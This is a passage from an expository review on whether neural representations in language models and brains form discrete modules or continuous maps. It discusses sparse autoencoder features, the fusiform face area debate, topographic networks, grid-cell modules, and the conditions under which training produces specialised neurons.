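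If features were separate items, they might be the real parts of a network. Olah suggests that interpretable features would create "the ultimate kind of modularity", because each weight could then be understood as a link between two features. But a sparse autoencoder always returns a list of features, just as k-means always returns clusters, so the list alone doesn't show that the features are separate.

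### Features that split

The researcher chooses how many features the dictionary holds, and a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. There are at least three possible reasons. The narrow features may be the real ones, which the smaller dictionary had too few features to separate. They may be combinations of more basic features that often occur together. Training can favour such combinations because using one feature for the whole combination lowers the penalty. Or they may be finer slices of something continuous.

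Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a dictionary could be a complete list of basic features. They first moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller one's reconstruction, so its list was incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found that many features were combinations of others. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

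The results make it hard to treat the features of one dictionary as the network's basic parts, but they don't show that the network is a continuum, since "scientist" and "Germany" could themselves be separate items. Leask and colleagues recommend either finding basic parts another way or choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. In the second case, features are useful functional units for a stated purpose, and another purpose may call for different ones. Concern about the method continues, as in the subtitle of *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which refers to "hidden polysemanticity and redundancy", meaning features with several meanings and features that duplicate one another.

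### Slices of a curve

Some features clearly belong to a continuous family. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, and the researchers found that it represents this count as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions of its activity. Such a curve, or its equivalent in more dimensions, is called a manifold.

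A sparse autoencoder divides this curve among features that are each active over a certain stretch. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that each fire when the animal is in a particular area. The features are real in the sense that each reliably indicates a range of counts, but the model's representation has no gap between one feature's range and the next. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) similarly compares such features to neurons in the visual cortex that each respond most strongly to edges at a certain angle and together cover all angles.

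A calculation shows how such slices can look like splitting features. Suppose the activity can lie anywhere on a circle, and the autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. The table gives the average error in rebuilding the activity, as a share of its squared length, alongside the error when the activity occupies only four separate points, each with its own feature.

| Features spread around the circle | Error, continuous circle | Error, four separate points |
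|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 0% |
| 8 | 5% | 0% |
| 16 | 1.3% | 0% |

On the continuous circle, every added feature reduces the error, so the dictionary has no natural size. With four separate points, the error stops falling after four features. In a real language model, the error may also keep falling because larger dictionaries pick up rarer items, so a researcher has to look at the activity between neighbouring features. If the points fill the space between them, the features are slices of a continuum, but if the points bunch around each feature, the features may be separate items.

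Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that changing the position on the circle changes their answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. This shows that a feature can need more than one direction, but it doesn't by itself show a continuum, because the seven days could occupy seven separate points on the circle with nothing in between.

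Slices are also easy to misread. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the counting curve in four publicly available models, including versions of Llama and Gemma. They found that descriptions written by another language model were wrong for some of the features that track position in a line. A feature that responds to characters 40 to 50 of a line is active in texts on all sorts of subjects, so someone who looks only for a common topic may invent one or dismiss the feature as meaningless.

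Low overlap between sets of features can mislead in the same way as low overlap between neurons. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that features for different kinds of spatial reasoning in language models overlap by only 12 to 18 per cent, and concludes that the tasks rely on largely distinct sets. That may be right, but two tasks that used neighbouring stretches of one curve would also share few features, and a larger dictionary, in which each feature covers a shorter stretch, could reduce the overlap further.

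### Lobes of features

Even if single features are slices, whole groups of them might form larger modules. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li and colleagues looked for groups of features that resemble the lobes of a brain. They counted how often each pair of features was active in the same text and calculated several measures of association. The phi coefficient gave the best results. If both features are active in n₁₁ texts, neither in n₀₀, only the first in n₁₀ and only the second in n₀₁, then

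φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)].

Suppose two features are each active in 20 of 100 texts. φ is 0 if they are active together in 4 texts, the number expected by chance, and 0.75 if they are active together in 16.

The researchers grouped features that tended to occur together, without using the features' directions. They found that features in the same group also pointed in similar directions. They also found a lobe for computer code and mathematics with every measure of association, which resembles Armstrong and colleagues' finding that some neurons serve both.

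This is better evidence than a clustering algorithm alone provides, because it compares two independent kinds of information. However, the null hypothesis was that features which occur together are spread evenly through the space of directions. Evidence against it shows that use and direction are related, but not that the lobes have borders.

If features ran smoothly from computer code to novels, an algorithm could still divide them into two groups, each in its own part of the space. The data would then contradict the null hypothesis even though there was no gap between the groups. Plots of the lobes can't show whether there is a gap either, because the researchers drew them with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can create gaps that aren't in the original data.

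A more demanding null model would contain no groups but keep a smooth relation between features' use and their direction. Posani and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested mouse neurons against a single stretched cloud. If features near the supposed border of a lobe occurred with their neighbours across the border less often than the null model predicted, that would be evidence for a real boundary.

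## When is a peak on a smooth map a unit of its own?

Unlike the features in a language model, brain tissue has a natural physical layout, so researchers can follow how function changes from place to place. They have done this most thoroughly around a part of the visual cortex that responds to faces, and since the 1990s they have disagreed about whether that area is a module or a peak on a larger map.

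### The case for a face module

*The Fusiform Face Area* (Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun, 1997) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. In 12 of 15 people, the study found an area in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, that was significantly more active when they looked at faces than at common objects. The researchers located this area separately in each person, then tested it with new comparisons. It also responded more strongly to faces than to houses or hands, so it probably doesn't process all objects or all body parts.

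These tests are good evidence of a preference for faces, but not of a border. The edge of the area lay wherever the difference between faces and objects stopped being statistically significant, so a stricter threshold would have given a smaller area.

Some researchers think the fusiform face area is specialised for faces. Others think it handles expert recognition of any kind of object, and responds most strongly to faces because nearly everyone is an expert on them. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result* (2023) describes both views as still under discussion. The dispute is about the area's role, and either role could belong to a separate module or to a peak on a smooth map.

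### The case for an overlapping map

Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues argued in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001) that the face area is part of a larger map of object shapes. They used fMRI to scan six people as they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures. fMRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, here about 3.5 millimetres across, and gives one response for each.

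The researchers split each person's data in half. To test whether the brain responded differently to chairs and shoes, they compared the pattern for chairs in one half with the patterns for chairs and for shoes in the other. If it was more similar to the pattern for chairs, they counted the identification as correct. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Voxels included | Correct identifications |
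|---|---|
| All that responded differently to different categories | 96% |
| The same, without those that responded most to either category in the comparison | 94% |
| Only those that responded most to small man-made objects | 94% |
| Only those that responded most to houses | 93% |
| Only those that responded most to cats | 85% |
| Only those that responded most to faces | 83% |

Leaving out the peaks made almost no difference, and even the face voxels carried information about other categories. Haxby and colleagues conclude that weak responses are part of how the brain represents an object. They compare this to colour vision. Neurons tuned to red and green may respond strongly to a reddish hue, but weaker responses from neurons tuned to yellow and blue determine whether it looks more orange or more violet.

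Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004), in *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, repeated the test with an artificial neural network as the classifier. The network classified new data correctly 83 per cent of the time, and largely the same voxels contributed to identifying every category.

### How each side answers the other

Defenders of a face module can reply that the brain may not use all the information that a classifier finds. Brain damage is more direct evidence, because some patients lose the ability to recognise individual faces but can still recognise other things largely as before. Haxby and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not explain these cases, but add that it is unclear whether damage confined to the region that responds most to faces can cause the deficit. Their experiment also tested whether the brain distinguishes faces from other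 things, whereas these patients cannot tell one face from another.

A widespread representation does not have to be continuous. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (2024) reports that 66 properties of objects affect responses across much of the visual cortex, but states that this does not imply continuous gradients. A representation made up of many small modules scattered over the same area would also look widespread.

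Each voxel also contains a very large number of neurons, so fMRI gives the same reading for two different arrangements. If a voxel responds to faces half as strongly as the centre of the face area, all its neurons might respond at half strength, as on a continuum. Or half of them might be face specialists and the rest might ignore faces, which would make them two distinct groups mixed together.

Recordings from single neurons can show whether a peak on a smooth map consists mostly of specialists or of an even mixture of specialists and other neurons. In 2006, Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues reported that 97 per cent of the visually responsive neurons in one face patch in the monkey brain were selective for faces. This rules out an even mixture at the centre of the patch. To tell whether the patch has a sharp border, researchers would also need recordings at regular steps from its centre into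 the surrounding tissue.

### How smooth maps could produce a face area

In *Interpreting fMRI data: maps, modules and dimensions* (2008), Op de Beeck, Haushofer and Kanwisher herself suggest a compromise in which several continuous maps of simple features overlap and together give rise to discrete modules for complex things such as faces.

For example, suppose one map represents roundness, another represents whether something is alive, and a third represents position in the visual field. Each has a broad peak for the values typical of faces, and the three peaks lie at the same place. The table shows how strongly neurons at different distances from the shared peak would respond to a face if their responses depended on the average of the three maps or on their product.

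| Distance from the peak | Each map | Average of the three | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 mm | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| 10 mm | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 15 mm | 20% | 20% | 1% |

Multiplying three broad peaks produces a single steep one, which could easily be mistaken for a module on a brain scan. But the product still falls smoothly, without a gap. A real border would require a further step, such as a threshold below which neurons don't respond at all.

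There is evidence for such maps. According to *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* (2023), earlier work suggests that specialised regions lie along broad gradients of properties such as size and whether an object is alive. In *Retinotopic Organization of Scene Areas in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) scanned four monkeys and found maps of the visual field inside regions selective for scenes. Such a region may therefore have a border defined by its response to scenes, while the part of the visual field it responds to varies continuously within that border.

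### Faces as one corner of object space

Bao, She and colleagues (2020), in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, went further and treated face patches as part of a general map of objects. They showed pictures of objects to AlexNet, an artificial network for recognising images, and calculated the two combinations of activity that varied most from picture to picture. One ran roughly from living to non-living things, and the other from stubby shapes to spiky ones. These two axes form an object space, with faces in the stubby, living corner and bodies with outstretched limbs in the spiky, living corner.

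In monkeys, the known face and body patches matched these two corners. The team found that neurons in another network of patches, whose role was unknown, preferred spiky, non-living things. This left one corner without a patch, so they looked for a region that preferred stubby, non-living things and found one. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a map than a good fit to regions that were already known. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) reports that single neurons in this small mammal, a relative of primates, are tuned to different sectors of the same space, including the one for faces.

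A continuous object space can still produce discrete patches in the tissue. The most informative test would use objects that resemble faces in this space but are not faces. If a face patch is a region of a general map, its response should depend on how close an object is to the corner of the space where faces lie. If it is a module for faces, its response should fall abruptly once objects stop looking like faces.

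*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) argues that a single two-dimensional brain map can show only a few of the many dimensions in visual cortex data, so patches that look separate on one map might be connected on another.

In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023), Plaza, Renier and colleagues trained people blind from an early age to recognise simple drawings of faces that a device had turned into sounds. The face area in the left half of their brains responded more strongly to these sounds than to those for other shapes. The area's stronger response to faces therefore doesn't depend on seeing them. But the sounds still conveyed shape, so a map of shapes could explain the result just as well as a face module could.

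### One network for faces and objects

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can control the training and damage any neurons they choose. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained one network to recognise individual faces, another to recognise kinds of objects, and a third to do both. The networks trained on only one task were poor at the other. Nothing prevented the third network from using the same neurons for both tasks throughout.

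To test this, the researchers switched off the network's filters one at a time. A filter is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image. They ranked the filters in each layer by how much switching each one off increased the errors on each task. They then switched off the top 20 per cent for one task and tested the network on both tasks with new images. In the later layers, losing the face filters mainly impaired face recognition, and losing the object filters mainly impaired object recognition. The early layers served both tasks.

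Kanwisher, a co-author, told MIT News in *An optimized solution for face recognition* that "we didn't build anything face-ish into our network". The double dissociation is good evidence that the later layers contain separable parts, though steep peaks could also produce it. The researchers also found that other visual categories separated to varying degrees, so faces may be an extreme case of a tendency that varies by degree.

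Damage also had graded effects in another experiment. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) silenced the face-selective neurons in an image network and measured how much worse the network became at recognising many kinds of image. The more strongly a category normally activated those neurons, the more its recognition suffered. The correlation was −0.61, so activation accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in damage. Silencing face-selective neurons in only one layer gave nearly the same correlation, −0.60. These neurons therefore mattered to some extent for other categories, as we would expect from a peak without a sharp edge.

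### Networks with neurons on a sheet

Neither of these networks has anything like a face patch, because their neurons don't have positions that affect training. *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex* (2024) describes a topographic network, in which neurons do have such positions. Margalit and colleagues fixed every neuron in an image network at a position on a flat sheet, with one sheet per layer. They trained the network to represent images well and to have nearby neurons respond similarly. Smooth maps of edge orientation formed in an early layer, and patches for categories such as faces formed in a later one.

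AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, extended this to a model that handles images, sound and text. They started from an already trained model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, and arranged all its layers on a single sheet. Further training on 4,364 videos minimised the sum of two terms, one that preserved the model's answers and another, with a weight of 20, that rewarded smoothness:

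spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between response similarity and proximity).

The proximity of two neurons is 1/(1 + the distance between them), so it is 0.5 for direct neighbours and 0.1 for neurons nine steps apart. The loss is 0.5 when similarity and proximity are uncorrelated, and it approaches zero as they become perfectly correlated. The formula has no term for faces or borders.

The model Topo-Omni developed patches that preferred faces, scenes, objects or words. Across ten kinds of stimulus, the responses of its face region correlated with those of the human face area at 0.88. The same training also produced smooth maps of the visual field in part of the sheet. A smoothness objective can therefore produce both gradients and patches in the same model.

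When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10 per cent of face-selective neurons in the part of the model that processes images, the model identified almost no faces, though it still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the regions for those other categories hardly affected face recognition. The method may explain part of the effect on faces. The researchers pushed the neurons' activity away from its usual pattern for faces instead of setting it to zero. This may have made the model report something else, as well as removing information.

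### Patches without separate functions

A copy of the model trained on the same videos without the spatial loss developed about as many selective neurons, and they were about as selective, but they were scattered over the sheet. The spatial loss therefore mainly changed where the selective neurons were.

A compact patch is therefore not evidence that a function is more separate than it would be in a network without patches. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that patches let researchers stimulate or suppress a whole region, as surgeons and neuroscientists do in brains. In an artificial network, however, researchers can select any neurons by number, so they can silence scattered specialised neurons as easily as adjacent ones.

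The maps also do not show whether the patches have sharp edges. The researchers blurred the maps to imitate the resolution of a brain scanner, which would make a sharp border gradual, and coloured only neurons above a threshold, which makes a gradual border look sharp.

To measure clustering, they used a version of a standard statistic called Moran's I. For N neurons with selectivities x₁, x₂ and so on,

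I = (N / number of neighbouring pairs) × (sum over neighbouring pairs of (xᵢ − mean)(xⱼ − mean)) / (sum over all neurons of (xᵢ − mean)²).

The score is high when neighbours are similar. Topo-Omni scored higher than the copy without the spatial loss for every function the researchers tested. For voices, its score did not differ significantly from that of brain scans averaged over 218 people.

But Moran's I can't distinguish a module from a continuum. Suppose ten neurons stand in a row and their selectivities rise from 1 to 10 in steps of 1. This smooth gradient has a Moran's I of 0.78. If the first five neurons instead have selectivity 0 and the last five have selectivity 1, they form two groups with a sharp border, but Moran's I is still 0.78. If either set of neurons were put in random order, its Moran's I would be about −0.11 on average.

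### Testing a border

A researcher might test a border on a map by checking whether places on the same side respond more similarly than places on opposite sides. On a smooth map, any line would pass this test, because places on the same side are closer together on average. For example, the similarity of two points on a 40-millimetre strip of tissue might be 1 − distance/40. If someone draws a line across the middle, two points on the same side are 6.7 millimetres apart on average, and two points on opposite sides are 20 millimetres apart. The average similarity is then 0.83 within the halves and 0.50 across the line, even though the middle of the strip is no different from anywhere else.

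The distance-controlled boundary coefficient avoids this problem by comparing only pairs that are equally far apart. Zhi, King and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance-controlled boundary coefficient* (2022). Researchers first group all pairs of points by distance. For each distance, they take the average similarity of pairs on the same side of a border and subtract the average similarity of pairs on opposite sides. They then average these differences, giving more weight to distances with many pairs of both kinds.

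The table applies this to the smooth strip and to a strip with a real border, where being on opposite sides lowers similarity by a further 0.30.

| Distance | Same side, both strips | Opposite sides, smooth strip | Opposite sides, strip with a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10 mm | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 16 mm | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Coefficient | – | 0 | 0.30 |

Zhi and colleagues used the coefficient to compare published divisions of the human cortex. Common divisions based on anatomy predicted functional borders no better than chance, while divisions based on brain activity at rest predicted them well. So function changes faster across some lines on the cortex than distance alone would explain, though these lines often don't follow the brain's visible folds.

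A smooth peak with no gap around it also gets a positive coefficient if the line is drawn where the slope is steepest, because function changes faster there than elsewhere. A researcher can distinguish a smooth peak from a real border by comparing points on opposite sides of the line at shorter and shorter distances. The difference in function shrinks towards zero on a smooth slope, but some of it remains at a real border however close the points are. Voxels several millimetres wide limit this test in brain scans, but in a network like Topo-Omni a researcher could compare individual neurons.

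An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has no such layout, so a researcher must define distance in another way to use the coefficient. If she uses the similarity of responses for both distance and comparison, the result will always be close to zero, because pairs at the same distance are equally similar by definition. She could instead measure distance by the connections between neurons and compare the neurons' effects on the output. A positive coefficient would then mean that the effects change more at the border than we would expect from the connections.

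### Sharp modules from smooth causes

Grid cells are the best-studied case of modules that arise from smooth gradients. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* (2021) describes recordings in which the spacing and orientation of grid cells' firing patterns fell into a few fairly sharp ranges, forming at least four modules. Yet according to the abstract of a talk by Sarthak Chandra on the scientific talks site World Wide, many properties of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex vary smoothly from top to bottom, including the inhibition they receive, their electrical resonance and their gene activity.

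*Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, *Nature*, 2025) explains how modules could arise from such gradients through a mechanism called peak selection. According to MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, peak selection combines a smooth gradient with the idea of local competition, which goes back to Alan Turing's explanation of patterns such as a cheetah's spots.

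It works in four steps:

1. Neurons excite and inhibit their neighbours, so evenly spread activity is unstable. Small ripples grow into a regular pattern.
2. Ripples with different spacings grow at different speeds, and the fastest one wins. One kind of interaction has the same range everywhere and makes a few separate spacings grow especially fast. On a graph of growth speed against spacing, these are peaks.
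3. A second kind of interaction changes its range smoothly from the top of the region to the bottom. It gradually raises some peaks and lowers others.
4. In most places, a small change leaves the same peak highest, so the spacing hardly changes. At a few places, another peak overtakes it and the spacing jumps.

In a simplified version, the favoured patterns have 1, 2, 3 or 4 waves per 120 centimetres, and the pattern that forms is the one whose number of waves is closest to the number set by the smooth gradient.

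| Place, from top to bottom | Waves preferred by the gradient | Spacing without competition | Winning number of waves | Actual spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 29 cm | 4 | 30 cm |
| 2 | 3.6 | 33 cm | 4 | 30 cm |
| 3 | 3.4 | 35 cm | 3 | 40 cm |
| 4 | 2.6 | 46 cm | 3 | 40 cm |
| 5 | 2.4 | 50 cm | 2 | 60 cm |
| 6 | 1.6 | 75 cm | 2 | 60 cm |
| 7 | 1.4 | 86 cm | 1 | 120 cm |
| 8 | 0.8 | 150 cm | 1 | 120 cm |

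The gradient changes more between places 3 and 4, which belong to the same module, than between places 2 and 3, which belong to different ones, so looking for abrupt changes in the gradient would not reveal the borders. The number of modules depends mainly on the number of peaks, so small changes to the interactions usually move the borders without adding or removing a module.

The earlier model by Kang and Balasubramanian also turns a smooth gradient into modules, but it predicts a constant ratio between the spacings of successive modules, derived from the geometry of triangular lattices. Peak selection predicts ratios close to those between neighbouring whole numbers, such as 2, 1.5 and 1.33 in the table.

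Kang and Balasubramanian report that the measured ratios average between 1.4 and 1.7. The three ratios in the table average 1.61, which is within that range, so researchers can't use the average to choose between the models. They need to know how the ratio changes from one pair of modules to the next. In another abstract for the talk, Chandra writes that peak selection explains existing data better than earlier models do. But four modules give only three ratios, so this evidence is limited.

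Grid modules are less separate in other respects. There is a gap between the spacings of two modules, but their cells lie in overlapping bands of tissue. *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules enhances encoding* (Redman, Acosta-Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) reports that properties vary even among the cells of a single module.

Smooth causes can therefore have discrete effects, so smoothness at one level doesn't show whether another level is smooth. In artificial networks too, weights that vary gradually may produce functions that fall into separate groups, so separate functions don't imply that training created sharp boundaries between the weights.

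The effect doesn't depend on repeating patterns. In *Bifurcation in space*, Wang, Jiang and Pereira-Obilinovic (2023) propose a similar explanation for why only some areas of the cortex hold information in working memory, even though all areas share the same basic circuit. A simple example is a row of circuits that each feed their activity back to themselves, with slightly stronger feedback in each one. If a circuit returns 98 per cent of its activity at every step, only 13 per cent is left after 100 steps. If it returns 102 per cent, its activity grows until it reaches a ceiling and stays there. A difference of four percentage points in feedback can therefore determine whether a circuit holds information.

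## Why does training produce separate parts in some networks and not in others?

Peak selection may explain why grid cells form modules, but it needs a smooth gradient across the neurons, which most artificial networks lack. If training divides such a network into separate parts, the cause must be in the data, the architecture or the objective.

### Variables that reach their lowest values together

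Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when a network saves energy by giving each variable its own neurons. They studied a linear network that carries several variables at once, such as an animal's position and its distance from food. If s is the list of variables and z the list of activations, the network calculates

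z = W_in s + b_in

and must then recover the variables exactly:

s = W_out z + b_out.

No activation may be negative, since a brain cell can't fire fewer than zero times a second. Of all the networks that meet these requirements, the theory describes the one that minimises

average of |z|² + λ × (sum of all squared weights).

Dorrell and colleagues call the result modular if every neuron depends on at most one variable, which fits the discrete model.

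Whether training produces separate parts depends on the constants in b_in. Suppose variables A and B each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that follows only A needs a constant of 1 to stay non-negative, and so does a neuron that follows only B. A mixed neuron with activation A + B + b needs a constant that offsets the lowest value of A + B. If A and B are sometimes both −1, that constant is 2. It adds 2² = 4 to the average squared activation, while the constants of the two pure neurons add 1² + 1² = 2. If A and B are never both low, a smaller constant is enough, and the mixed neuron may have a lower average squared activation than the two pure neurons combined.

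The table compares three invented datasets. "Energy" means average squared activation, and the mixed neuron is whichever of A + B and A − B has lower energy.

| Combination | Independent | Correlated | One corner missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 25% | 49% | 20% |
| A = 1, B = −1 | 25% | 1% | 10% |
| A = −1, B = 1 | 25% | 1% | 10% |
| A = −1, B = −1 | 25% | 49% | 0% |
| A = −1, B = 0 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
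| A = 0, B = −1 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Correlation between A and B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Energy of two pure neurons | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Energy of one mixed neuron | 6 | 4.08 | 2.2 |

Only the third dataset favours mixing. The network still has to recover A and B separately, so the mixed neuron can't fully replace the pure ones, but it lowers the total energy by doing part of their work.

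Statistical independence is therefore not the deciding factor. Independence guarantees pure neurons, because two independent variables will sometimes reach their lowest values together. But A and B are far from independent in the second dataset, and training still favours pure neurons there. A neuron that follows A − B would hardly vary, so it would need little activity if the rare case of A = −1 and B = 1 did not force it to keep a constant of 2. In the third dataset A and B are uncorrelated, yet training favours mixed neurons because one corner of the variables' joint range is empty.

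For two variables measured from their averages, the exact condition for pure neurons is that

(lowest value of w₁A + w₂B)² + 2w₁w₂ × (average of A × B) > (w₁ × lowest A)² + (w₂ × lowest B)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. (The formula assumes that each variable's lowest value is no farther from its average than its highest. If it is farther, one reverses the variable's sign.) A single pair of weights that breaks the inequality is enough to make mixing optimal.

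The condition can also be shown geometrically by plotting the data with A on one axis and B on the other and imagining a rubber band stretched around the points. If A and B are uncorrelated and range from −1 to 1, pure neurons are optimal when the band encloses a circle of radius 1. A full square leaves space between the circle and the corners, so pure neurons remain optimal if a small corner is cut off. If the cut reaches the circle, mixed neurons become optimal. If A and B are correlated, the band must enclose an ellipse instead of a circle for pure neurons to be optimal.

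Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the prediction by finding the best linear network for many artificial datasets. In one case, removing a single data point turned pure neurons into mixed ones. A standard measure of statistical dependence did not predict which networks would mix. The theory predicts only whether neurons will mix, not how much, but the most mixed neuron tended to be more mixed when the data violated the inequality by a larger amount. A smooth change in the data could therefore leave a network cleanly divided up to some point and then make it increasingly mixed.

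### Beyond linear networks

The theory covers only linear networks, but the same pattern appeared in non-linear ones. In one test, a network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. The network developed separate neurons for the two answers when its activity had to be non-negative and training penalised both activity and weights, but not without these constraints. Leaving out combinations at the corners of the range, such as low region numbers with low position numbers, produced neurons that mixed the two answers, but leaving out those along the diagonal did not.

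Networks that had to produce two waves behaved similarly. The waves shared neurons when one had exactly twice the frequency of the other. This fits the theory because cos t and cos 2t can never both be −1, as cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1. The networks gave the waves separate neurons when the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, in which case the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values.

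Dorrell and colleagues use the same idea to explain two conflicting experiments on grid cells. Butler and colleagues (2019) found that grid cells encoded only position when animals learned where rewards were. Boccara and colleagues (2019) found that the cells' firing patterns warped towards the rewards. In the first experiment, the animals also foraged for rewards in random places, so every combination of position and reward could occur. In the second, the rewards stayed in the same places all day. Dorrell and colleagues simulated this difference by varying the share of rooms with fixed rewards. The network used separate neurons for position and reward unless every room had fixed rewards, in which case the neurons mixed the two.

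The network is sensitive to rare cases partly because it must recover every variable perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors in exchange for lower energy, the optimal network ignored very unlikely combinations. In the correlated dataset above, such a network might make errors on the rare combinations and mix A with B after all.

The same study describes how pure neurons can look mixed. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination, and each neuron followed one object. To someone who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons following the third would have seemed to respond to both, because its position partly predicted theirs. Some of the mixed selectivity that researchers report in brains and networks may come from variables they did not measure.

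### Tasks that depend on context

A shopper picks a ripe banana to eat now but avoids ripe ones when buying for tomorrow, so the right choice depends on the combination of ripeness and context. As in the earlier example of detecting exactly one of two features, a simple readout can't produce the right choice unless some neurons mix the two variables non-linearly.

A network can handle two contexts, such as "now" and "tomorrow", in several ways. It can have a separate group of neurons for each context, active only in that context. It can use the same neurons for both but keep the contexts in subspaces at right angles. Or it can mix all the variables without any such structure. According to Johnston and Fusi's *When and why modular representations emerge*, separate groups of neurons appear for complex tasks like these only when the input is low-dimensional.

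Johnston and Fusi (2024) give the details in an earlier version, *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on stimuli that usually had three relevant features, four irrelevant ones and two possible contexts. Each feature had its own direction in the low-dimensional input, while each direction in the high-dimensional input stood for a particular combination of features, such as a green square. They also varied the number of tasks in each context.

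| Input | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional | Separate groups of neurons | Separate groups of neurons |
| High-dimensional | No clear structure | Separate subspaces |

Two mechanisms seem to be at work, and the first depends on the number of tasks. A network can always make its tasks solvable by handling each context separately, but it may also succeed by dividing the stimuli in some other way, for example by size. Each extra task rules out some of these alternatives, so learning many tasks pushes the network towards handling each context separately, either in different groups of neurons or in different subspaces.

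The second mechanism is learning speed. A partly mixed input contains a simple component, with one direction for each feature, and a component made of combinations of features. Johnston and Fusi trained networks on each component alone. Separate groups began to disappear at the point where networks learned faster from the combinations than from the simple component. Adding irrelevant features slowed learning from the combinations, so the groups persisted even when inputs were more heavily mixed. Whether neurons form groups may therefore depend on which solution training finds first, rather than on which is best in the end.

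In one map of their results, Johnston and Fusi count a network as modular once more than 5 per cent of its hidden neurons are active in one context and nearly silent in the other. This is a low threshold, since the rest of the layer may still be mixed. However, they also found distinct clusters when they plotted the neurons' average activity in the two contexts. They chose the number of clusters with a statistical criterion, and the same criterion found only one cluster in the input.

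Separate groups can also slow learning. Compared with networks whose activity was unstructured, networks with separate groups learned a new context faster if its rules matched those of an old one, but learned unrelated contexts more slowly.

The initial weights also matter. According to *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023), when a network starts with very strong output weights, training changes almost nothing except those weights. This is called the lazy regime. The neurons keep their initial random responses, so the paper concludes that their activity has no modular structure. The same task can therefore produce groups in one network and none in another that differs only in its initial weights.

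### Scarce neurons and connections

The groups of neurons in Johnston and Fusi's networks form without any restriction on the connections. Béna and Goodman limited the connections between two groups of neurons, but even that did not guarantee specialisation, as described in the first section.

In Béna and Goodman's 2021 experiments, a few links between two groups of neurons were enough to keep specialisation low. Each group had 100 neurons, so there were 10,000 possible connections in each direction. Two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1 per cent of these connections were present, which means a Q above 0.49 out of a possible 0.5. The third, based on trained masks, rose more gradually but stayed low until fewer than about 11 per cent were present. The groups needed to exchange only a single bit, but the training objective did not discourage them from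 sharing more.

The experiments also exposed a problem with testing specialisation by training a new readout. A new readout could identify the digits very well even when the connections within the groups were random and untrained, because the activity still contained most of the original image. Béna and Goodman solved this by forcing the activity through a bottleneck of five neurons, which can carry a digit's identity but little else about the image.

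In the 2025 study, Béna and Goodman varied the neurons, the connections and the data, and found that several conditions encouraged specialisation:

- **Few connections.** This mattered most when each group received only its own digit.
- **Few neurons.** This mattered most when both groups received both digits. The groups specialised once they were too small for one of them to recognise both.
- **Different kinds of input.** Specialisation was stronger when the two groups received letters from separate sets than when both received digits from the same set.
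- **A shared output.** When each group had its own output and the more confident group decided, one group often made all the decisions and learned both digits.

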